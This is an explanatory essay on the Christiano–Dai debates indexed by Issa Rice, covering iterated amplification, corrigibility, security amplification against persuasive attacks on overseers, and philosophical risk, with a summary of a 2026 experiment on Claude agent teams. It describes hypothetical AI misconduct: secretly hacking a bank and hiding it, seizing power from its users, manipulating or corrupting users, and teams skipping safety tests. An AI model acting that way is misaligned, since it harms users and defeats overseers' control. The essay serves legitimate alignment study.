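# Issa Rice's index of the discussions between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai

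## What the index is, and the proposal under discussion

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their users want. In the late 2010s, one of its most discussed proposals was iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's scheme for training an AI on tasks too hard for any person to judge unaided. Many considered it the most complete agenda in AI safety, as Nguyen noted in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), though people who did not work on it directly were often confused about what it was. Wei Dai was one of its most persistent public questioners, and Christiano answered him. In 2018, Issa Rice, who compiles reference pages on AI safety, collected their exchanges in a single list.

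Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, according to the EA Forum's page *Paul Christiano*. Dai came to alignment from cryptography. Rice's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* begins in 1994 with the cypherpunks' mailing list and includes Crypto++, a library of cryptographic code, and b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash that the Bitcoin white paper later cited. In 2009 Dai introduced what became updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks a policy for every situation it might face instead of revising its plans after learning which situation it is in. His posts on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed, begin in 2010.

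Rice makes lists partly out of irritation that nobody else has made them. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice recalls that people kept saying the world had only about sixty AI safety researchers, but nobody listed them, so Rice built a site called AI Watch to track them. Rice also calls writing a timeline a way of doing "due diligence" on a topic before forming opinions about it. The comment counts in the Dai timeline date from 15 February 2018, two weeks before the date of the list of discussions.

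### The list and its limits

Rice's *List of discussions between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai* (2018) is part of the Cause Prioritization Wiki, a site Rice started as a college freshman so that people could argue in public about which causes deserve the most effort. A bibliography on Pablo Stafforini's website gives the date as 28 February 2018 and includes the only available description of the contents, a machine-written abstract. According to the abstract, the discussions cover anthropics (how to reason from the fact of one's own existence), decision theory, metaethics, existential risk, corrigibility and the difficulty of alignment. These topics are plausible, since Dai had been writing about most of them for years, but a machine-written abstract is weak evidence of what a page contains. Its claim that the collection offers "valuable insights" also seems too strong for a set of links.

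The abstract does not mention where the discussions took place, but many exchanges of the period were in comment threads. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable statement of his views, refers readers to Dai's comments on Christiano's blog and to posts and discussions on the forum LessWrong.

The bibliography dates the list to 28 February 2018, before most of the standard explanations of iterated amplification appeared. According to LessWrong's page *Iterated amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's outline reached that forum on 5 March 2018 and Christiano's essay on corrigibility on 27 November. The first paper with experiments came out in October. The February date is a good one for the list itself, but some entries may have been added later, because the wiki was still growing. When Hurford and Davis announced a rival site in *Announcing PriorityWiki* (2018),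 the host of the Cause Prioritization Wiki replied that it had been inactive for about two years but that new content was being added again.

Rice also compiled a companion index on the same wiki, the *List of discussions between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano* (dated 21 March 2018), which covers Christiano's exchanges with another well-known critic. According to its machine-written abstract, the list is in chronological order. Both indexes help readers find the discussions, but neither analyses the disagreements or judges whose arguments were stronger. Dividing the Christiano–Dai exchanges into one dispute about corrigibility (roughly, an AI's disposition to help its user and keep the user in control) and another about philosophy is an interpretation that does not come from Rice.

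Rice came closer to analysis in *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a page on a personal wiki. It links to the Yudkowsky list, so its present form must be later than that list. The page divides the field's disagreements into questions and sub-questions. One is how big a deal "the things Wei Dai worries about" are, which Rice lists in brackets as metaphilosophy, metaethics and human safety problems. Another is whether corrigibility has a basin of attraction, meaning that a roughly corrigible AI would tend to become more so. Rice answers neither and complains that such debates rely on very few examples, chiefly humans versus chimps and the Go program AlphaGo. Rice adds that they often come down to differences of intuition. This leaves little to work with for an outsider who cannot see inside the other person's head, a problem that also applies to the exchanges with Dai.

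### How iterated amplification works

Training an AI system requires a way to tell how well it is doing. In Go the rules settle who won, and people can label photographs. But nobody can immediately score an economic policy or the defence of a large computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call such tasks "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The usual workaround is to reward something measurable that correlates with what people want, such as the satisfaction users report. An AI that strongly optimises for that measure may learn to manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

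Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the difficulty as a trade-off between safety and capability. An AI trained to copy a person stays within the range of known human behaviour, which makes it safer but limits what it can do. If it is trained towards a broad goal instead, it may find better methods than any person would, but use them to pursue a goal that somebody specified slightly wrong. Christiano's proposal is an attempt to exceed the limit on capability using only the safer kind of training.

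The proposal starts with an overseer, a person whose judgments train the model. The overseer receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones. Copies of the current AI assistant answer those, and the overseer uses their answers to write a reply to the original question. This step is called amplification, since the overseer with assistants can do more than either the overseer or one assistant alone. Because the arrangement is slow and expensive, the next step, distillation, trains a single fast model to directly give the answer that the whole arrangement would have reached. The new model then replaces the old assistants, the overseer takes on harder questions with better help, and the cycle repeats.

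Go-playing programs already work somewhat like this. In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught player, a network proposes moves, and a search procedure uses the network many times to find better ones. The network is then trained to predict the result of the search. Cotra treats the search as amplification and the training as distillation. The rules of Go determine who wins, but the only standard for a good transit plan is the one implicit in how the overseer splits the question and weighs the replies, so the model has to learn the overseer's values along with the skill.

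The method can start without a good assistant. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, the model begins by answering at random and is no use to the overseer. The overseer answers easy questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help, the overseer can then answer questions that split into easy ones, and the model learns those answers too. This repeats with harder questions, so the model is always learning from answers slightly better than its own. Cotra's outline instead assumes that the first model is already nearly as capable as a human assistant. A commenter under the essay called this misleading and reported that Christiano had said he would probably correct it.

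Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. In one, the system must work out where a given item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated *k* times. It can answer for 20 shuffles by asking where the item lands after 10, then asking where an item starting from that position lands after 10 more. The system could look up the effect of a single shuffle but had to work out everything else by splitting questions. It learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples.

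So the loop can run stably without an answer key. The experiment shows little more than that, because a short hand-written program took the overseer's place. Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real questions.

### A worked example

The same paper gives the example of a city choosing between two designs for its transit system. An overseer splits the choice into three questions: which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Three other people each split one of those questions into three more. The question of usefulness, for instance, becomes whose needs each design serves, how many passengers it can carry, and how reliably it runs. Nine people at the bottom answer these questions directly and pass their answers back up. The whole process takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 small pieces of human work.

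The next step is to train a model to give the answer at the top of that tree directly. A new overseer with a bigger question splits it into three parts and gives each to the model. The overseer does one small piece of work and makes three calls that each stand in for 13 pieces, so the result stands in for 1 + 3 × 13 = 40 pieces. This is the size of a tree one layer deeper, 1 + 3 + 9 + 27. After another round of distillation, the next overseer's result stands in for 1 + 3 × 40 = 121. Each round turns a count of *S* into 1 + 3*S*, so ten rounds after the original 13 the count is 797,161. No overseer has done more than split one question and read three replies. A commenter on Cotra's essay did the same calculation with two assistants instead of three, starting from a useless one, and got 2ⁿ − 1 people after *n* rounds.

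These totals count the human judgments that the model's answer is supposed to match. The tree only produces training examples, and the model does not carry out 40 steps internally. It can reach the answer by a shortcut, which is faster but makes it harder to tell how the model got there.

The totals also assume perfect copying. In the toy experiments, the model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was learning to imitate. The amplified system also lost some accuracy. It did slightly worse on questions at one depth than the model did on questions one level shallower, because it needed several of the model's shallower answers to be correct at once. If the overseer needs three calls to be right and each is right 95 per cent of the time, the combined answer is right about 86 per cent of the time, and the next round starts from that lower accuracy. Christiano's remedy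 is reliability amplification, which means asking many copies of the model and combining their answers. Three copies that are each right 80 per cent of the time give a correct majority about 90 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but copies of one model may well make the same mistake.

If the tree never stopped growing, it would be what Christiano calls HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates that same person, who also has access to the machine, and so on without end. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in 2016, Christiano called it the best precisely specified model he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though also a pretty problematic one. Nobody could build HCH, but the rounds of training are supposed to approximate it, so considering it is a way of asking what one would be trusting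 if the training succeeded.

Most people use the term for the plain tree, where each person sees a question and returns an answer. But Zhu reports that by 2018 Christiano used it for a stronger version, in which the people can also talk to one another directly and share a common memory. Zhu also warns against picturing the trained model as a tree of little humans, since only the amplification step resembles one.

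### What must hold at each round

The argument for the scheme is inductive. If the first assistant is safe, and every round turns a safe assistant into a safe and more capable one, then the thousandth assistant is also safe. The argument fails if even one round does not preserve safety.

In each round, an overseer with several assistants must be more capable than one assistant alone, but only slightly. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together are 10 per cent better than one, the model still has something to learn from. The training questions must also include the sub-questions that overseers will ask, or the assistants will be weakest where the overseer relies on them. And the gains must keep adding up from round to round. Cotra states this as a threshold of general ability. A person above it, with enough time, memory and similarly able helpers, could eventually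 solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. The proposal requires some people to be above this threshold, a very strong claim that Cotra lists as an assumption.

For safety, distillation must not introduce harmful behavior. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the simplest version, in which a model learns purely by imitating a person who has access to that same model. Zhu says people commonly mistake this for all that Christiano had in mind. In the fuller scheme, the amplified overseer also rewards the new model for actions the overseer approves of, questions it about its reasons, and occasionally audits it thoroughly. For the audits to work, the overseer must remain more capable than the model, so each new model should be stronger than the last one but much weaker than the amplified system that trains it. Zhu describes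 this as two steps forward and one step back. The audits also require a way to find out a model's real reasons, which Zhu lists among the open problems.

Amplification must be safe too, and it can go wrong even when every assistant means well. In Zhu's example, the operator wants more revenue for YouTube. One group of assistants proposes raising the number of views, and another group, competent but unaware of why the views were wanted, does so by counting each view three times. A strange and compelling argument could also mislead a whole group of assistants at once. Zhu concedes that with a hundred layers of delegation, the assistant at the bottom would by default have a badly distorted idea of what the operator cares about. In reply, Christiano proposed that each round preserve corrigibility instead of a faithful copy of the operator's values, on the theory that an assistant that keeps checking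 whether it is being helpful will catch its own distortions.

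## Does corrigibility survive amplification?

Christiano wanted every round of amplification to preserve corrigibility, and he explained why in *Corrigibility*, first posted in June 2017. He used the word broadly, so obeying an off switch is only a small part of it. A corrigible AI, in his sense, helps its users find out whether they built the right AI, correct it if they didn't, understand what it is doing, make better decisions, and stay in control of their resources.

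An AI would need a very detailed understanding of people's values to run the world on their behalf, but much less to predict that they want a robot to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Christiano also argued that recognising a misleading plan is easier than inventing one, so an AI clever enough to deceive its overseer should be able to predict that the overseer would object. This prediction should get easier as AI improves, and researchers can check it on weak systems first. Because an AI could predict the objection without caring about it, Christiano proposed training it to act on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include a preference for staying in control. He admitted that the argument mostly covers situations similar to those in training.

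His second argument is that corrigibility tends to repair itself. An AI that simply pursues a slightly wrong idea of its user's values will pass the error on to any successor it helps build. A corrigible AI wants the successor to have the user's actual preferences, and even with a rough idea of them it can tell that the user would want the idea improved. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. The group's values may drift during amplification, but the group will keep correcting the drift unless it becomes large enough to destroy corrigibility.

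This is the "basin of attraction" in Rice's list of open disagreements. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a later critique, describes the basin as an abstract picture of engineers testing a design and fixing the problems they find, while the AI doesn't interfere. On that reading, much of the pull towards safety comes from the engineers. Christiano called his own essay rambling and not at all formal. He gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that anyone could state in advance.

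### Why the overseer should see only small pieces

Corrigible people can still go wrong. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that one day in every million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification fixes this, because the other copies of him won't feel the urge that day. It doesn't help against a clever argument for sabotaging the group, because the argument would persuade every copy. Christiano calls such an input an attack.

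His solution, security amplification, is to keep anyone from reading anything complicated enough to contain an attack. If the group can split any large question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on a person, every piece is safe to read, and an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one member. Building groups out of groups increases the required complexity further, until no feasible attack is left. The drawback is that every overseer becomes a low-bandwidth overseer, who sees only a very small part of the task.

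Christiano sketched a way to measure a question's complexity by how unlikely a well-meaning person is to pick it at random. If μ(*Q*) is the probability of picking question *Q*, its complexity is −log μ(*Q*). Half the time, this person picks some larger question and then takes one of its *N* sub-questions. "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu, and each possible parent adds to its probability. A sub-question is therefore simpler than its parent if that parent accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the combined probability of all the possible parents. With 16 sub-questions the threshold is 1/32, so each sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

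Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and hoped for a better one. But this definition makes the trade-off clear, because the security comes from discarding context.

Christiano also estimated how many small questions people could test for attacks. One person writing a question every 30 seconds, full time, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Deliberately searching for dangerous questions should find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a team could check the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, but didn't know where in that range attacks would start.

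Some abilities are lost when tasks are split too finely. Christiano's example, which he credits to Dai, is translation. If no translator may look at a whole French sentence, the quality falls. After enough rounds of splitting, nobody in the tree knows French, and the best they can do is advise consulting a dictionary. Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway, which would produce an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He thought this could be acceptable if enough copies together could still work out how to learn from outside sources, including human experts.

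### Dai's objection

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (spring 2018), Dai argued that corrigibility may be lost in the same way as French. Rice's list has an earlier date, so it can include the post only if Rice added it later.

A translator relies largely on trained reactions that they can't put into words, and these mostly don't occur unless the translator reads a sentence in context rather than three words of it. Dai thought that being helpful works similarly. From introspection, Dai concluded that being corrigible involves building a model of the user, using it to work out what the request means, and then choosing an action that balances the request, the user's values and, above all, the user's control. People do this without knowing how. In iterated amplification, they would do it while deciding how to split a request into smaller tasks. If that decision is split up too, no one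 sees enough to use the skill.

Dai expected the resulting overseer to be too literal. It would misread ambiguous requests without noticing the ambiguity, because doing so takes a good grasp of the language.

Christiano's proposed solution was for the tree to learn from outside sources, and Dai raised two objections. First, the low-level assistants contribute little beyond carrying out literal instructions, so it is unclear why anyone should use them instead of training a model directly on the outside sources. Second, the outside experts are also people, so showing them large pieces of a problem risks corrupting them, while small pieces won't draw out what they know. Dai tentatively concluded that there is no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

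Dai's objection is strongest where Christiano's security argument is most explicit. Christiano needs each piece to lose information about its origin, and Dai points out that a person needs some of that information to know how to help. But the translation analogy doesn't show that helpfulness depends as heavily on context. Recognising a lie may take much less context than translating a joke, and Christiano's original case for corrigibility relied on easy judgments of that kind.

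### Two senses of the word

In much of the comment thread, Dai and Christiano discussed what they disagreed about. Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make some money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that the user thinks this is wrong. Dai counted this as a failure of corrigibility, while Christiano considered it a failure of competence that a capable AI should easily avoid. Christiano would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it.

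Once this was clear, Dai wrote that the post had "seriously misunderstood" Christiano's meaning, but pointed out that *Corrigibility* did list helping the user make better decisions, which seems to require a good model of the user. Christiano agreed that his essay had been unclear, and explained that he had meant an AI that helps as well as it can, however limited its abilities. Dai then added a correction at the top of the post, saying that it uses "corrigibility" slightly differently from Christiano.

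Dai and Christiano used "corrigibility" in two senses. Dai's included a fairly high level of skill at understanding the user, while Christiano's was about what the AI is trying to do, so a clumsy assistant could satisfy it.

They did not settle exactly what Christiano's sense is. Dai had asked him to complete the sentence "It actually means ___", and he replied that even "to the best of their abilities" was not quite right and that he had no simple definition. Another participant, William, who largely defended Christiano's approach, classed the bank hack as a failure of intent because the AI had pushed a rough model of the user's morals too far without asking. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely and that there was no training method he believed would ensure it.

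Christiano separated corrigibility from alignment, by which he meant that the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that successfully pursued someone's long-term values might take power away from them for a while to expand faster and keep them safe. Christiano would call that AI aligned but not corrigible. His intuition was that corrigibility implies alignment but not the reverse.

The correction changes where Dai's objection applies more than it answers it. Christiano's plan had three steps: reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, find out whether this creates a basin of attraction, and make the AI competent enough to be inside the basin. He thought Dai's concerns mattered most for the third step. Good intentions may not be enough to get an AI into the basin if it is too literal to understand its user.

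### Does skill at understanding people grow with amplification?

Christiano was not optimistic about finding a small set of basic reasoning steps that would already be good at modelling users and noticing ambiguity. He hoped for a core that would stay corrigible and get better at these things as it was amplified. This concession narrowed the dispute to whether the improvement would happen and, if so, whether it would happen early enough.

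Dai worried that an AI might reach roughly human ability overall while still understanding people much less well than a human assistant does. It would then have to refuse many requests or make many mistakes, just when people were starting to rely on it. Christiano replied that understanding the user is one of many things that affect how safe an assistant is. He also thought that an AI's skill with people would depend mostly on the trained model's capacity and how the model used that capacity, and much less on the early stages of amplification. Neither had evidence, so the question is open.

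Dai asked to see the method applied to translation, and supplied a subtly ambiguous 20-word sentence about unruly pupils who could sit still for only a few seconds. Christiano's procedure starts by trying all 19 ways of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, assistants list the likely meanings of both halves, and others judge which combinations make sense. Each half can be cut again. Each person's work is clearly useful, but Christiano conceded that the tree of questions would have to go a lot deeper to find the second reading, possibly with a search through a very large database, and that running the whole tree would be exponentially slow. The example shows how translation could be split up, but not that the procedure would detect the ambiguity, which is what Dai doubted.

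Another open problem is how the system would learn from mistakes. When a neural network mistranslates a sentence, the training procedure adjusts each connection according to how it contributed to the error. Dai saw no equivalent for a huge tree of questions answered by people who don't change. If linguists have missed some concept, every overseer will make the same mistake, and consulting more of them won't help. William suggested working backwards from the wrong answer, asking at each step which replies should have been different. Christiano expected instead to add the mistake to a database of experience that the system could use in later decisions. He wasn't sure what that should look like and thought some trial and error was unavoidable.

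Christiano did agree with Dai that the method needs the full set of sub-tasks to be not much harder to learn than the task itself. Dai pointed out that a model might easily learn to predict a property of a molecule from measurements, while working out the answer through a tree of sub-tasks might require simulating quantum mechanics, which is much harder to learn. When the sub-tasks are much harder, the system would have to rely on patterns that work for reasons nobody understands, and their safety would need a separate argument.

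### Does the overseer still need to be human?

Dai originally pictured the overseer as a person with a day to think. He described it that way to Christiano in March 2016, and Christiano didn't correct him. According to Dai, security amplification was introduced that October and completely changed the picture. The assistants at the bottom would now lack common sense and a normal understanding of language. Dai wished Christiano had told readers in big letters to throw out their old intuitions.

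William defended the new version by arguing that overseers can prepare for as long as they like, even if they see very little at a time. Researchers could train the overseers in AI safety, write a manual on how to split questions corrigibly, and spend a long time trying to trick the overseers before letting them start.

Dai asked what such training could consist of. If the overseers can't use their natural understanding of people, they can only model the user by following explicit steps, which makes them "human transistors" in a machine somebody else designed. Anyone who could write those steps could presumably program a computer to follow them.

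Christiano gave two reasons for keeping the method. First, the program might be far too slow to run, and the rounds of distillation could turn it into something fast enough to compete with other AI. Second, people who see only small inputs can still do much more than any hand-written rule. He thought the first reason mattered more, and he agreed when Dai pointed out that it doesn't require people at all. He thought that if iterated amplification worked, there was about a 50 per cent chance that it would start from an explicit algorithm.

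This narrowed the disagreement considerably. Both men accepted that the human overseer is optional in some versions. They still differed on whether a small corrigible core could be learned from people. Dai suspected that somebody would have to write it by hand, and Christiano didn't share that suspicion. But Dai said he no longer had a strong intuition either way if corrigibility did not include skill at modelling the user.

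Dai then asked whether anything short of building the AI could settle the rest. It seemed to Dai that clear results would take far more amplification than could be managed by Ought, a research organisation running experiments on factored cognition, which means solving a problem by dividing it among people who each see a small part. Christiano was more hopeful, expecting progress on the theory of corrigibility and experiments showing how people split up complex tasks and where this goes wrong. He thought that if the approach succeeded, all the major uncertainties could be resolved before powerful AI existed. But he also saw a significant risk of losing faith in the "pure" version, and thought it would be very hard to tell in advance whether a messier one was safe.

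### Evidence from teams of AI agents

Christiano had conceded from the start that a group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible. For example, someone could ask "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look innocent, but together they make the system optimise for a guess about the user. He recommended asking instead what to do *given that* the first answer is only a best guess, which allows the system to check with the user.

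AI agents now divide up real work, so researchers can measure how a group compares with its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model on the same job. In the basic team, a project manager split the job into eight modules, one for each coder. The coders could not message one another. The experiment used five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

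One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how to trade lives against money. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 against $500 for discharge. Catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which alone brings the average to $1,445.

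Teams caught fewer cases than single agents, by about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on its own was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in a team.

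Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member assumes that a problem is someone else's job. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to attempt a fix when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the behaviours after being told each run's outcome, which may have strengthened the link between the behaviours and the scores, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The same explanation worked much less well for the recommender.

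This differs slightly from the loss that Dai predicted. The coders had access to the context, since they shared a workspace and could have run the whole program at any time, but they mostly stayed within their own modules. A low-bandwidth overseer would have the same narrow job but couldn't look further.

Among the remedies tested, having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. Christiano's security argument rules out such a lead, because nobody in the tree may see the whole task. It would allow the written specification, which resembles William's manual for overseers. On its own, the specification raised the sepsis score by about 15 points, apparently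 by making the agents more cautious within their modules, but its effect varied across models.

None of this tests Christiano's proposal directly. The agents had already been through safety training as individuals, and nobody distilled the team into a new model or repeated the process, so the experiment doesn't show whether corrigibility survives repeated rounds. Nobody tried to attack the team with a misleading argument, the danger that small inputs are meant to prevent. The score also doesn't measure corrigibility in Christiano's sense, because a team that saved money at the expense of patients was still pursuing one of its two assigned goals and wasn't hiding anything from its user. The toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues did repeat the cycle, but they used a short program as the overseer and had no user to help or mislead.

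A commenter in the 2018 thread suggested a closer test. A malicious expert would recommend actions to an agent in a simulated environment, and some of those actions would be deceptive or designed to seize influence. A tree of people, each seeing only a fragment, would have to catch every bad one. The commenter asked whether Ought planned to try this and was told there were no plans, "but it would be interesting".

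## Can philosophy wait until after powerful AI?

Dai thought that even if corrigibility survives amplification, so that the thousandth assistant tries as hard to help its user as the first did, things could still end badly because the user may be wrong about what to ask for. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that people find these questions hard. One example is whether simulated minds can suffer, which a civilisation running trillions of them would need to know.

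Dai at first saw three ways for AI to turn out well in this respect, and later added two that other people had suggested:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems beforehand and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and the AI works out the answers itself.
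3. The AI learns philosophy from people, or consults simulated people.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years on the problems.
5. AIs are corrigible, and enough users care about getting philosophy right. The AIs protect those users and their share of the universe until they have answers.

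The last two routes made Dai slightly more optimistic. But Dai thought competition, the difficulty of getting everyone to agree, and people's unreliability made it hard to follow any of the routes without something going wrong. The list may also be incomplete. Shmi, commenting on an earlier version of the post, objected that nobody outside mathematics should claim there are only a fixed number of ways for something to happen, and Dai's list had already grown from three to five.

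Dai explained why philosophy might be hard to automate in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). People keep changing their minds in response to new arguments and counterarguments, and they never know when they have reached the right answer. Dai compared this to a kind of Turing machine (an idealised computer) that can revise its output any number of times. The output may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether it will change again. Dai later named Christiano's 2018 paper with Irving and Amodei, on having AIs debate each other, as a likely influence on this emphasis on endless rounds of argument.

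Someone who owned one such machine and didn't understand it would want a copy. The obvious method is to train a model on the machine's behaviour, but Dai objected that some of what happens inside the machine is hidden, and that nobody could check that the copy would settle on the same answers. The alternative is to protect the original, which for philosophy means stopping technological progress or having AIs take their final goals from simulated people who live in a safe virtual environment.

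Christiano did not comment on the 2019 argument. Dai mostly debated it with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Christiano answered Dai directly in threads from 2018, which are also later than Rice's list.

### How a helpful AI could corrupt its user

Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Even an AI without bad intentions could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could offer them things that parts of their minds can't resist, like a stronger version of addictive video games. While looking for ways to improve the world, it would in effect be searching for whatever people mistakenly approve of. If a user asked for help with an ethical question, it could produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

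Dai asked Shah to think of the user as "a really badly designed AI", full of security holes and confused about its own values. A much more powerful system can't safely ask such a person to judge any action it is considering, so it has to ask smaller questions, as it would with a low-bandwidth overseer. This protects the people who train the AI, but users still read whole arguments and live in a world that the AI is changing.

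One of Dai's two technical hopes was an AI that helps with philosophical questions at least as well as with technical ones. Users could ask it whether an argument is good or merely persuasive, or whether a new technology is likely to corrupt them. Dai suggested building it by finding better ways to apply iterated amplification to philosophy, or by training models to imitate human philosophers.

The other hope was to undo the damage afterwards. If the designers had solved metaethics and built the solution into the AI, it could work out a user's real values, preserve them while the user's own thinking was corrupted, and eventually restore the user. The simulated people in their safe environment could serve a similar purpose by showing what uncorrupted people would conclude.

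Both hopes depend on doing some philosophy early. An AI can't distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones without a standard for good arguments, and deciding which simulated people to trust already requires a judgment about values.

### Christiano's narrower problem

Christiano told Dai that the danger was "a real problem", but thought it deserved its own name and its own research.

In April 2018, Christiano limited "alignment" to what the AI is trying to do, the sense now called intent alignment. Under this definition, an AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned. He treated moral errors the same way, so an AI that harms simulated minds because it hasn't noticed that they matter can also be aligned. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned.

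He expected the two kinds of failure to need totally different techniques. Shah, who defended the same division, thought an AI that means well but makes mistakes seems much less likely to cause human extinction. Shah also expected a well-motivated AI to easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they do. Dai agreed that realising this was easy but thought actually helping was much harder.

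In another 2018 thread, Christiano asked why people who can make philosophical progress today would lose that ability once they had powerful AI assistants, when they would have had far more time to think and would know more. He also complained that the story about people going astray had little to do with AI, since it applied equally to a civilisation that never built AI and gradually invented other powerful technologies. One reply was that the answer depends on who "we" are. If a single team builds the first powerful AI and takes control of the world, everything depends on that team's philosophical competence, which the AI might corrupt.

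### Can people buy the time?

With a corrigible AI, people don't have to settle a wide range of philosophical questions before building it. An older view held that they did, because they would have to lock in their answers at that point. Christiano thought the problem of how to deliberate was "relatively easily postponed", since nobody needs to solve it until they start deliberating. But he added that helping people avoid errors in deliberation might be more urgent, and such errors were much of what worried Dai.

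Christiano also had a way to protect the deliberation from competition. If aligned AIs do the competing and trading, their owners' values don't have to change to keep up. In the extreme version, a person lives in a box, reflects at their own pace, and takes control of their resources once they are mature enough. Dai had already pointed out flaws in schemes like this. Christiano accepted that the schemes weren't totally satisfactory, but he didn't think the flaws were likely enough to change his priorities.

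A bigger difficulty is that few people may want this protection. Christiano thought most people don't care whether their values drift. Shah was very pessimistic about an AI helping with metaphilosophy if its operators saw no need for it, and preferred to work on persuading people to be cautious. Dai thought it would be much easier to convince a small number of AI designers to build in the protection than to convince every potential user to want it.

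Shah expected that people could agree on norms for using AI. Dai asked why the same optimism didn't also make alignment less urgent, since people could agree to delay AI until they had solved alignment. Shah answered that stopping AI means interfering with a process already under way, whereas the norms for its later use are still open, and people accept limits more easily on things they don't have yet. This is plausible, but it is a guess about politics, and Shah admitted starting from an intuition and then looking for the reasons behind it.

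Waiting is also hard to define because, as Dai pointed out, whether an action is irreversible depends on whose values one uses. A negative utilitarian, who gives priority to reducing suffering, might want to spend everything on preventing space colonisation and count any other use of the money as an irreversible loss. Alex Turner, who was working on AI systems that avoid large side effects, replied that a sensible measure of impact doesn't require the true values. In Turner's experiments, an AI behaved as desired when penalised for changing its ability to achieve various goals, even randomly chosen ones. This penalty probably works better for drastic physical actions than for persuasive arguments, which mainly affect people's minds.

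So Christiano seems right that people don't have to finish philosophy before they build AI. But they do need to stay sane and in control while they work on philosophy, which may require some of the same philosophy.

### Will AI speed up persuasion more than philosophy?

Christiano claimed that these problems have little to do with AI, but he made an exception for the possibility that AI will speed up other kinds of progress more than it speeds up deliberation. People would then face new technologies and new means of persuasion before they understood how to handle them.

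Christiano sketched a version of Dai's case to see what it would have to assume. Human values might be so sensitive to their environment that the changes of a single generation could halve the value of the future. There might be a 50 per cent chance that AI speeds up such changes radically more than it speeds up the understanding of how to prevent them. That understanding would also have to make a real difference to what people do. He noted that the argument needs several such steps to hold at once.

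Christiano roughly estimated a chance of more than one in three that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 years of subjective time, and thought that misalignment would then destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. A third of 20 per cent is an expected loss of a little under 7 per cent, or about 0.3 per cent a year. He guessed that working on how society's values change was about ten times less cost-effective than working on alignment. Dai considered the two risks comparable and put both above 20 per cent if superhuman AI came that soon, but didn't know how to argue this with Christiano.

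They were closer on what to do about it. Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers working mostly on AI motivation and none on the corruption of values, and suggested that even a risk ten times smaller deserved at least two. Christiano was happy with a ratio of ten to one, which would also mean about two researchers.

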